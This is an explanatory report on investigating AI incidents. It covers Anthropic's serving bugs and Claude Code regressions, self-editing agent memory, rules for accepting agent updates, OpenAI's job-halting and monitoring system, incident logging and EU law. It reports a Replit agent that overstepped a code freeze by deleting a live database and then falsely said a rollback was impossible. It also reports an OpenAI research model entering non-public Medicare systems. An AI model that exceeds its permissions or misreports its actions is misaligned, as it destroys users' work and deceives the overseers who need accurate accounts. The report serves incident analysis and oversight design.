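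The fault affected some people much more than others because routing was "sticky". Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its follow-up messages would probably go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

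### Garbled text and missing words

On 25 August Anthropic installed a wrong setting on the TPU servers behind its own developer interface. A feature meant to speed up the servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. The answer to a question in English might include a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault had nearly the opposite effect, because it could remove the most likely token. Before the serving software draws the next token, it discards the least likely ones, usually keeping just enough to cover 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. That requires sorting tens of thousands of candidates whose probabilities are spread over many chips. To save time, Anthropic used a routine called approximate top-k, which finds the most likely candidates quickly but may make small mistakes among the unlikely ones.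 On TPUs, it sometimes dropped the most likely candidate. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" 97%, "located" 2% and "Lyon" 1%. If "Paris" is dropped, the software will pick "Lyon" one time in three.

The cause was a fault in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip. In December 2024 engineers had noticed that the most likely token sometimes vanished when the temperature was zero. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to arithmetic. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers, so two parts of the program could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025 the engineers released new code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. Removing it exposed the separate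 fault in approximate top-k, which the workaround had been hiding.

This makes it hard to name one change as the cause, because the failures needed both the August release and the compiler fault, as with the hotel's weights and prompt. The release triggered the failures but would have been harmless with a sound compiler, and the compiler fault had done no noticeable damage while the workaround was in place. Anthropic chose the compiler, the routine and the release date, so its customers could reasonably hold it responsible whichever part they blame.

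### How the faults hid one another

The table shows which faults Anthropic has linked to which models on its own services.

| Model | Wrong servers | Garbled text | Missing best token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; repair complete by 16 September | 25 August to 2 September | Suspected, never reproduced |
| Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | None reported | 25 to 28 August | None reported |
| Haiku 3.5 | None reported | None reported | Confirmed, from 25 or 26 August to 4 September |
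| Opus 3 | None reported | None reported | Suspected, until 12 September |

A Sonnet 4 user who complained on 30 August could have been affected by any of the three faults, or none. Repairing one fault would not have stopped the complaints, so engineers might have thought the repair had failed. Haiku 3.5 was much easier to diagnose because it had only one fault, and Anthropic first observed the missing tokens there. When faults overlap, an investigator can learn more from a model, chip or platform that has only one of them than from the product with the most complaints.

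The dates were also misleading. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change, which was routine. The change had only enlarged a fault that was already 24 days old, so reversing it would presumably have brought misrouting back to around 0.8% and made the problem look solved.

Anthropic's tests missed these faults. Before a release, the company runs benchmarks and safety tests, engineers try the model by hand, and a small "canary" group of users gets the change first. Anthropic admits that it relied too much on noisy tests, and notes that Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Noise can hide a fault of this kind. Suppose, for illustration, that the right servers fail 2% of test questions and the wrong ones fail 10%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only to 2.06%, and detecting that by the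 usual statistical standards would take about 760,000 answers before the change and as many after it. With 16% misrouted, the rate rises to 3.3%, and about 2,500 answers before and 2,500 after are enough.

A replay test would normally help here, but it needs the inputs that failed. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not reported. The company presents this as a drawback of protecting users, which is fair, although software could count Thai characters in English answers without anyone reading them. The compiler fault would also have made a replay unreliable, because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could fail once and then work.

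Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), was most interested in the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of a program against a known answer. A unit test could give the top-k routine a list of probabilities and check that it always returns the largest, with a tiny fraction of the work needed to grade thousands of answers. Hearn has a point, but a test that ran the routine in isolation might well have missed a fault that depended on the surrounding operations.

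### Which repairs were rollbacks

Anthropic rolled back the setting that garbled text. It had done so for Opus 4.1 by 28 August, but Sonnet 4 kept producing garbled text until 2 September. Anthropic has not explained why the problem lasted longer on Sonnet 4.

Anthropic also rolled back the new token-choosing code, first for Haiku 3.5, then for Opus 3 after users reported matching symptoms, and finally for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. The engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but the precaution was sensible because the fault is unusually hard to reproduce and waiting for proof would have left users exposed to it. The rollback could only hide the compiler fault again. For a lasting repair, Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with a slightly slower exact version and worked with the compiler's developers on a fix.

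Fixing the misrouting required new code because the routing logic was wrong. Anthropic began releasing the fix on 4 September and finished on its own services and Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September.

### Claude Code's decline in spring 2026

About six months later, users of Claude Code began complaining that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected two related products but not the developer interface.

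| Change | In effect, 2026 | Models | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Anthropic reversed it |
| Old reasoning deleted too often | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Anthropic corrected the code |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Anthropic removed them |

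Effort controls how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent on most tasks, so Anthropic made medium the default. Users could switch back, but most didn't, even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent.

The second change was a software fault. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, which gives the model a record of why it made each edit. To make resuming a session cheaper, Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, the program deleted it again at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude kept working with less and less of that record. The deletions also stopped the program from reusing stored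 text, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

The fault got through human and automated code review, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed the fault in most sessions, then made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later had its own models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the fault when it was given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

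The third change, a new line in the system prompt, was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. It limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing showed no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus models. Anthropic says the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it alone on the old prompt might not have revealed the problem.

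By Anthropic's dates, only the first two of the three changes overlapped, for about 12 days, though InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes all three as overlapping. None was officially in effect between 10 and 16 April, but people who had not installed the corrected version may still have had the second change.

### Whether Anthropic had learned from 2025

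In September 2025 Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints. In a Hacker News thread also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a user asked why the continuous testing had not caught the prompt change or the deleted reasoning.

Anthropic may have applied the lesson too narrowly. In 2026 it could immediately confirm that the developer interface and the software running the models were working properly, whereas finding faults there in 2025 had taken weeks. But Claude Code adds its own prompt, settings and memory handling, and a test that sends questions straight to the model bypasses them. Even a test of Claude Code would miss the second fault unless it left a session idle for an hour, then resumed it. The prompt line is harder to excuse, because a broader set of tests detected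 its effect soon after release, and Anthropic could have run those tests beforehand.

Anthropic's new promises cover this gap. The company said it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, have more of its staff use the public version, and gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits.

Serving faults also continued. Some customers of the developer interface received lower-quality answers for almost ten hours on 22 and 23 April 2026, according to a copy of Claude's *Incident History*. The fault affected only structured outputs, which are replies that the software forces into a fixed format.

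### What customers could find out

A Thai word in an English answer showed that something had gone wrong. In 2025, a customer with access to both Anthropic's own interface and Bedrock could have narrowed down the cause by sending the same prompts to the same snapshot through both. Misrouting was far rarer on Bedrock and the other two faults did not occur there, so a clear difference would have pointed to the serving software, and moving to Bedrock would have contained most of the problem. In 2026, comparing Claude Code with direct calls to the model would have been similarly useful.

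Large customers could also study their own records. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls and posted her findings on 2 April 2026, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She dated the decline to February. If she was right, Anthropic's account is incomplete, because the earliest of its three changes came on 4 March. However, a change in the tool's behaviour in such records may partly reflect a change in the work people gave it. Anthropic had also begun to hide more of the model's reasoning, which left users with less to examine, as Tech Newsday's *Developers report declining reliability in Anthropic’s Claude Code tool* notes.

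Customers could not see which server had handled a request or tell whether there was one fault or three, so they depended on Anthropic's notices, which were incomplete at first. In a notice of 29 August 2025, preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic attributed poor answers from Opus 4.1 to a software rollout and said it was still reversing the rollout for Opus 4. The later account gives 28 August as the last day of the fault for both models. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced two further faults but did not mention garbled text from Sonnet 4. It gave 4 September as the end of the misrouting, about 12 days before the repair had reached all of Anthropic's own services. Someone who relied on that notice to investigate a bad answer from 10 September would have wrongly ruled out misrouting.

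### The suspicion of deliberate degradation

Many users suspected that Anthropic was secretly lowering quality to save computing power, but Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, observed that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, but that this time a botched upgrade had made Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours.

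The faults Anthropic disclosed fit that denial. Putting Thai words in English answers saves no computing power, and Anthropic fixed the missing tokens by switching to a slower method. The faults also began and ended with software releases, whereas deliberate throttling would probably follow demand. However, Anthropic's head of reliability, Todd Underwood, acknowledged capacity problems during much of July and August, and two of the three faults involved features meant to make the servers faster. Most likely, efforts to save time and money accidentally lowered quality.

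Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. On 9 September a customer writing in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) demanded change logs, routing percentages and rollout times as proof. Eight days later Anthropic published much of this information, but not the underlying records. Without those records, outsiders can check whether its account is consistent but can't tell whether it is complete.

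The 2026 case is less clear-cut because Anthropic lowered the default effort deliberately, and its own tests had shown a small loss of intelligence. Anthropic again said that it never intentionally degrades its models, which is accurate if "model" means the weights. But subscribers were paying for Claude Code, and Anthropic had knowingly made its default answers slightly worse in return for speed. A message in the program explained the change, although Fortune (2026) reported that many users felt the company had not drawn attention to it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, adds that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

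Anthropic's motive is harder to establish. The company said it was responding to complaints about delays and heavy token use. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that it denied that a shortage of computing power or the needs of its new Mythos model had played a part. The deleted reasoning is poor evidence of a plan to save computing power, because the deletion forced the servers to reprocess text they could have reused. Lower effort does reduce Anthropic's computing costs, however, and only the company's internal records could show how much that influenced the decision.

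## Agents that change their own memory and tools

In the GPT-4o, Grok and Claude incidents, someone had released new software or edited a prompt, so investigators had a change to look for. An agent's behaviour can also change without any release, because the agent edits its own memory as it works and relies on tools that other companies run. Many agents also send messages, spend money and delete files, and rolling back the software does not undo those actions.

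### Changes that nobody releases

Suppose the hotel chain gives its booking agent a memory. After several guests complain about having to confirm changes, the agent saves a note that guests dislike confirmation questions. A week later it writes a reusable procedure for moving bookings, based on the conversations that finished fastest, and the procedure leaves out the confirmation. Meanwhile the booking supplier alters its "change date" function. The weights, system prompt and product version number are the same as at release, but the agent now moves bookings without asking guests to confirm.

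Some developers deliberately build agents that change their own memory or tools. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) cites Reflexion, a method in which an agent uses written feedback on past attempts to improve later ones, and Voyager, an agent that builds a collection of reusable skills.

A safety test covers the memory and tools the agent had during the test. If the hotel tested its agent with an empty memory and found two unconfirmed cancellations in 1,000 requests, that result still holds for an empty memory, but it is weak evidence of how the agent behaves after reading the note. Testing every possible memory is infeasible, since even ten notes, each present or absent, give 1,024 combinations.

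Two customers' copies of the same agent can differ because each has its own memory. Replit, whose agent builds apps, saves each project's state at intervals. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the saved state includes "agent memory", which covers the project's structure and the user's preferences. Two customers using the same model on the same day can therefore get different results from the same request. A replay test on a clean copy may not reproduce either customer's incident, so an investigator needs that customer's agent memory as it was at the time of the incident. A fault that exists in only one copy is also hard to spot from incident counts.

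The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that keep learning through changes to their weights. Its example is a coding assistant that passes a test for refusing to write malware. Users occasionally object to refusals, some for legitimate reasons such as testing their own company's security. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it, and the test result no longer describes how it behaves.

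An operator can delete a harmful document from an agent's memory, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights, so the essay treats memory as the easier problem. But by the time someone finds the hotel's bad note, the agent has already written a procedure based on it, and that procedure remains after the note is deleted.

Memory is also the more immediate problem. According to the Oxford essay, continual learning at scale in the most advanced models is probably some way off. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes medical agents that improve themselves through use as an aspiration. The Oxford essay suggests limiting how far a system may drift from its tested state, with an automatic retest beyond that limit, and logging what the system learns. It says neither idea is fully developed.

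### A rule for accepting an agent's own changes

Lonkar's proposal, from November 2026, lets an agent suggest any change to itself but not adopt one permanently. A separate process freezes the suggested version and tests it on new cases that played no part in creating it. The change goes forward only if it meets three conditions:

- It improves at least one main objective by a set minimum, compared with the version in use.
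- It does not lower any protected ability by more than a set amount, compared with a fixed reference version.
- It passes every mandatory check, such as limits on tools, data access and spending, however well it scores.

The fixed reference prevents slow decline, which also worries regulators of medical updates. Replacing the reference requires a separate test, and the losses allowed at each replacement add up. On a scale from 0 to 1, if each of five replacements is allowed to lose 0.01 and the current version is allowed to lose another 0.02, the agent can end up 0.07 below the original.

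An average improvement is not enough to pass. The rule calculates a cautious estimate of the gain, which also allows for an evaluator (often another AI model) that overrates the new version:

cautious gain = measured gain − √(2 ln(1/e)/n) − [measured bias + √(8 ln(1/c)/m)]

*n* is the number of test cases, and *m* is the number of separate cases on which both the evaluator and a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of people, grade the two versions. The measured bias is how much the evaluator overstates the gain on those separate cases, on average. The small probabilities *e* and *c* are the accepted risks that each estimate is wrong. They shrink with the square of the attempt number, as in Sun and colleagues' continual validation, so the total risk stays within 5% however many changes the agent suggests.

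Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten suggested updates. Each update was equally likely to be good (a true gain of 0.25) or harmful (a true loss of 0.10). The minimum gain was 0.05. The table shows the number of series in which a rule accepted at least one harmful update.

| Evaluator's bias towards the new version | Rule that ignores bias | Full rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
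| 0.10 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| 0.25 | 2,997 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| 0.25, but the checking cases show only 0.05 | Not reported | 3,000 of 3,000 |

The jump between the second and third rows occurs because a harmful update appears to change nothing with a bias of 0.10, and so fails, but appears to gain 0.15 with a bias of 0.25. For the first update in a series, with 20,000 cases in each sample, the rule that ignores bias subtracts about 0.02 from that gain and accepts the update. The full rule subtracts about another 0.29 and rejects it. In the three series without a harmful acceptance, all ten updates were probably good by chance, since that should happen in about three of 3,000 series.

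The last row comes from a separate simulation in which every update was harmful and the checking cases were unrepresentative. Checking cases could easily be unrepresentative for a real agent too. For example, if an update makes the agent's answers longer and the evaluator favours long answers, checking the evaluator on requests that need only short replies will miss most of the bias.

The full rule also needs a lot of data. With 5,000 cases in each sample, it accepted between 53% and 76% of the good updates, and with 20,000 it accepted all of them. In a more demanding example with three measurements, Lonkar calculates that the first update needs 84,564 cases for each measurement and the tenth needs 158,247. The trusted procedure has to grade 67,651 of the 84,564. These figures are deliberately cautious, but no hotel could collect nearly that many cases before letting its agent save a note.

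The statistical part of the rule therefore suits occasional, large changes, such as a month's worth of new procedures tested together. An agent updated that way would change in numbered steps, much like an adaptive model. For everyday notes, the rule would have to rely mainly on its mandatory checks. A fixed limit on cancelling bookings without confirmation needs no test cases and applies regardless of what the agent has written in its memory. Lonkar tested only the statistics, and notes that the method has not yet been tried on a real agent.

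### What a recovery package can restore

A change that passes these tests then goes through a trial with limits on the users, tools or actions involved. Someone must have explicit authority to stop the trial, and the agent must not change itself during the trial. For agents that can alter records, Lonkar suggests running the new version without letting it act, or having a person approve each action.

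If the trial goes badly, the operator restores the earlier configuration. Restoring an old prompt may not be enough, because the new version may have reorganised the memory in a form that the old one cannot read. Lonkar lists what a full recovery package may need:

- the earlier configuration, with the versions of its tools and their interfaces
- the switches that turn features on and off, and the routing settings
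- a copy of the memory, or a tested way to convert it back
- any other steps needed to restore service
- for outside systems the agent has changed, actions that compensate for the change, and a process for handling the incident

The operator should test this procedure before needing it. The last item differs from the others because the operator doesn't control those outside systems. Suppose the hotel's agent wrongly pays a supplier, emails a guest and deletes a booking. The table shows what remains after the hotel perfectly restores last week's agent.

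| Action | After the software rollback | What might help | What may be impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The supplier still has the money | A refund, if the supplier or bank cooperates | Fees, or a bill the hotel could not pay in the meantime |
| Message | The guest still has the email | A correction | What the guest has read, forwarded or done because of it |
| Deletion | The booking is still missing | A separate backup | Anything recorded since the last backup, and a room that someone else has taken |

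A refund or correction is a new action that can itself fail or cause harm. *AIR* (2026), a study of incident response for agents, gives its system separate scores for detecting an incident and repairing the damage. It gives no repair score for some incidents because they were irreversible.

Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before enabling a change and controlling them more strictly. The hotel could hold outgoing payments for an hour, or mark bookings as deleted and erase them a month later. Both measures make the service slower or more expensive, which is a reason to limit them to actions that could do serious harm.

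### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and by SaaStr's count had warned the agent 11 times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

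Fortune (2025) quotes the agent's reply: "I destroyed months of work in seconds." The agent also wrote that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. The agent's account is poor evidence of the cause, as are Grok's explanations of its own posts.

The agent's permissions explain more about the deletion. Lemkin had assumed that the app's test and live versions used different databases, but both used the same one, and the agent could write to it. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, which a model may fail to follow. If the database had blocked changes during the freeze, the agent could not have deleted the records, whatever text it read or produced. Nobody has publicly linked the deletion to a recent update or to something in the agent's memory, and ruling either out would require Replit's records.

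The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback would not work and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Vanlightly, a software engineer, writes that Lemkin performed the rollback anyway and got his data back. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, and neither Fortune nor SaaStr reports any records as permanently lost. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

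The false answer could have done more damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it and started rebuilding, he would have given up recoverable data. An operator should therefore check the documentation for recovery options or ask a person at the company, and never rely on the agent that caused the problem.

SaaStr reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", said it should never be possible, and announced changes within 72 hours. Replit would automatically give each app separate development and live databases, and by default the agent could work only on the development one. Replit would also make it easier to restore earlier versions, let the agent read the internal documentation, and add a mode for planning without changing anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the database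 separation as a beta release.

Separating the databases is the most valuable of these changes, because it would have prevented this deletion even if the agent had behaved the same way. The planning mode helps less because, as SaaStr notes, it lets users talk to the agent safely during a freeze but doesn't enforce the freeze.

By default, a Replit rollback restores the app's files, the conversation and the agent's memory, but not the database. The live database has a separate restore function, which goes back seven days on the Core plan and 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. Restoring only the app may leave old code running on a newer database that it can't use. Restoring the live database to the moment before a deletion also removes every legitimate record that customers have added since, so it's important to discover the deletion quickly even when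 the backup is perfect.

Lemkin was fortunate that the agent deleted data that had a saved copy. If it had emailed those 1,206 executives instead, Replit's rollback could not have retrieved the messages.

### The Medicare portal breach

Lemkin found out about the deletion almost immediately, but in 2026 Australia's government took nearly three months to learn that an OpenAI model had entered its systems.

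On 18 June an OpenAI research model that was looking into the cost of Australian public healthcare reached non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) counts four affected government systems and gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the Medicare portal |
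| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing earlier training and testing, after a separate incident in July |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency concerned |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

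Of the 84 days before the email, OpenAI spent about two months unaware of the breach and nearly four weeks investigating it. The company said it had wanted to give a complete account and should have shared its early findings sooner. We agree, because a one-sentence early warning, "our model entered this system on 18 June", would have let the agency start preserving its own logs in August. The agency was also slow to respond, taking another 12 days to contact OpenAI.

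Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). The damage appears to have been limited. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI said the model had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither side had found evidence that it reached personal records. Albanese said the model had also written files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining that claim in late September, and OpenAI's published account did not confirm it.

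This dispute shows how evidence from an agent incident can be split between organisations. OpenAI had records of what its model tried to do, and the government had the servers that would hold any files. OpenAI could have shut down the model and deleted its weights without learning whether the files existed. The delay matters to both sides because server logs and backups are often deleted after a set period. If the government had kept only 28 days of backups, as Replit's more expensive plans do, the copies from before 18 June would have been gone by mid-July, a month before OpenAI noticed anything.

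### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system for stopping the company's research models. OpenAI says the system tracks model jobs across its research computers, including training, testing and data processing, and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Model output also stops if the system itself fails.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* that OpenAI uses monitoring models to check the reasoning and actions of models in training. Depending on the risk, the monitoring models raise an alarm or pause the job. A job needs permission each time it requests more output, and a central system can withdraw that permission. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to others. Customer products have separate shutdown arrangements.

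Stopping everything when the control system fails is sensible in research, where an unnecessary halt mostly wastes time and computing power. It would be harder to justify for an agent that hospital staff depend on, because a sudden halt could hurt someone. That kind of agent needs a safe fallback, such as handing its open tasks to a person.

The 35 seconds begin with the decision to stop, so the total delay depends mostly on how quickly someone makes that decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that, under a rule OpenAI announced in August, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that a security alert is a false alarm, or the process is halted. An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven actions in 35 seconds, but 360 in half an hour. An automatic pause is therefore worth using for the most dangerous actions, even if it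 causes many false alarms.

In June nobody gave a halt order because nobody at OpenAI had noticed the breach, so faster stopping would have made no difference without better monitoring. Halting a model's output also doesn't cancel actions it has already started, such as a scheduled payment or a program running on another company's server. After a halt, the operator still has to check each of the job's recent actions, which requires a record of them.

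### What developers should record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an incident record should contain and groups possible causes into three categories. System factors, such as training data and the system prompt, apply wherever the agent runs. Contextual factors, such as a broken tool or a misleading web page, arise in a particular task. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in the agent's work, such as overlooking an error message. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

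An investigator needs evidence to test each of these explanations. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what a company should include in an incident report from what it should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant extracts, with private details removed | Every input and output of the model and the software around it, including written reasoning, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
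| System | The exact version, harmless settings and links to public documents | Training and test details, and a log of changes for each new version |
| Tools | Each tool's version, abilities and access requirements | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

For serious incidents, they also want developers to give investigators secure access to the same model version to rerun the incident.

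Few public records come close to this. The AI Incident Database's summary of the Replit deletion says the agent "reportedly" ran destructive commands and wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. The summary helps identify the event, but it has too little detail to establish whether the model, the shared database or an earlier message was most to blame. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent.

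The framework has a gap for agents that edit themselves. It calls for a change log with each new version, but the hotel's agent wrote its note between versions. Complete activity logs would show the note when the agent read it, but perhaps not why the agent wrote it. If the agent wrote the note on 3 March, the hotel deleted the conversation after 30 days, and the incident happened on 20 May, an investigator could see the instruction but not the complaints that led to it. The hotel should log every change to memory, with its time and source, and keep each entry for at least as long as the note is in use.

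Storage cost is the weaker objection to keeping so much data. If an agent makes 50 model calls per task and each call reads 20,000 tokens, or about 80 kilobytes of text, saving every input in full takes 4 megabytes per task. A company running a million tasks a day would hold 120 terabytes after 30 days, which would cost about $2,400 a month at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month. Screenshots and copies of databases would add considerably to the bill, but the company could limit that by saving them only before risky actions.

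Privacy is a much stronger objection. A complete log of a personal agent might contain a user's emails, medical questions, purchases and passwords. Most users will never be involved in an incident, but a thief, a curious employee or a court order could expose any of their logs. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend keeping complete logs for a limited period, or longer if an investigation requires it. They cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its rules.

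Keeping logs for thirty days is enough for an incident like Lemkin's but not for one like the Medicare breach, which took about two months to discover. Some business customers also have agreements that the model company will store nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest limiting who can get such an agreement. A customer with a good reason to need one, such as a hospital, could keep the logs itself.

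They also suggest keeping logs longer where an incident is more likely or would be more serious, for example when an agent can make purchases or give financial advice. This is better than setting one period for everyone. If an agent only summarises documents, the company could delete its logs after a few weeks with little harm. For an agent that can make payments, send messages or delete data, the company could erase the conversations on the same schedule but keep a short record of each action for a year or more, listing the time, the tool, the account affected, the configuration and the memory notes in use. The company could use that record to work out whom to warn, though it would not explain every mistake.

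## Who must answer and report under European and American law

Logs can show what an AI system did and which change caused it. The law determines whether the company needed approval for that change, whom it must tell about the harm and who pays for it, but much of that law is only now taking effect.

### What is in force in December 2026

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and triaging emergency patients. They also include AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

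In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Law | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | From 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
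| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 |

Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from the Act until its design changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A provider therefore has a reason to release a system in November 2027 and then leave it unchanged, even if an update would make it safer.

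Providers probably have nothing to report under Article 73, the Act's rule on reporting incidents, until December 2027. The rule was not postponed and has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply yet. The Act also exempts older systems.

### When a change needs a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

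Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined those changes at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The exemption mentions only systems that keep learning, but the definition of a substantial modification also leaves out planned changes. If a provider retrains an adaptive model in planned, numbered steps, those changes should therefore be exempt too.

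This is much like the FDA's change control plans, except that for most of the listed uses the provider carries out the assessment itself, and no outside body has to agree to the list of planned changes before the provider relies on it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider could be tempted to list every update it can imagine. The changes must still stay within the limits of its risk assessment, but a regulator might not examine those limits until someone had been hurt.

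Schnurr's examples show how unclear it can be whether a change is a substantial modification. A retailer buys software that ranks job applicants, then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos. That probably counts as one. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the model on the past year's applications or lowers the shortlist cut-off in the settings. If the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model and accuracy shifts, the answer depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such a swap. Schnurr also lists changes that don't involve retraining, such as new tools, revised system prompts and reconfigured filters, among those that could count.

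A planned update to one system can also cause problems in another. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses the score to set how sensitive its alarm is afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that the alarm is more sensitive for patients who score above 10%. A routine update improves the first system and lowers one patient's score from 12% to 8%. The alarm is now less sensitive for that patient, although nobody has changed the alarm system and neither provider has made a substantial modification.

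Small updates can add up in the same way. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic check of whether a series of minor changes amounts to a substantial one, but warns about the extra burden. A less burdensome safeguard would be to compare each update with the version the provider originally assessed, as the FDA recommends for medical devices. Schnurr also wants routine updates to generally remain outside the regime. That is reasonable for products that change every week, but companies that would benefit, including Apple and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared.

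### When someone else becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider. So does a company that changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a company that builds a tool for filtering job applicants on a general-purpose chatbot is the provider of that tool, even if it has not modified the chatbot.

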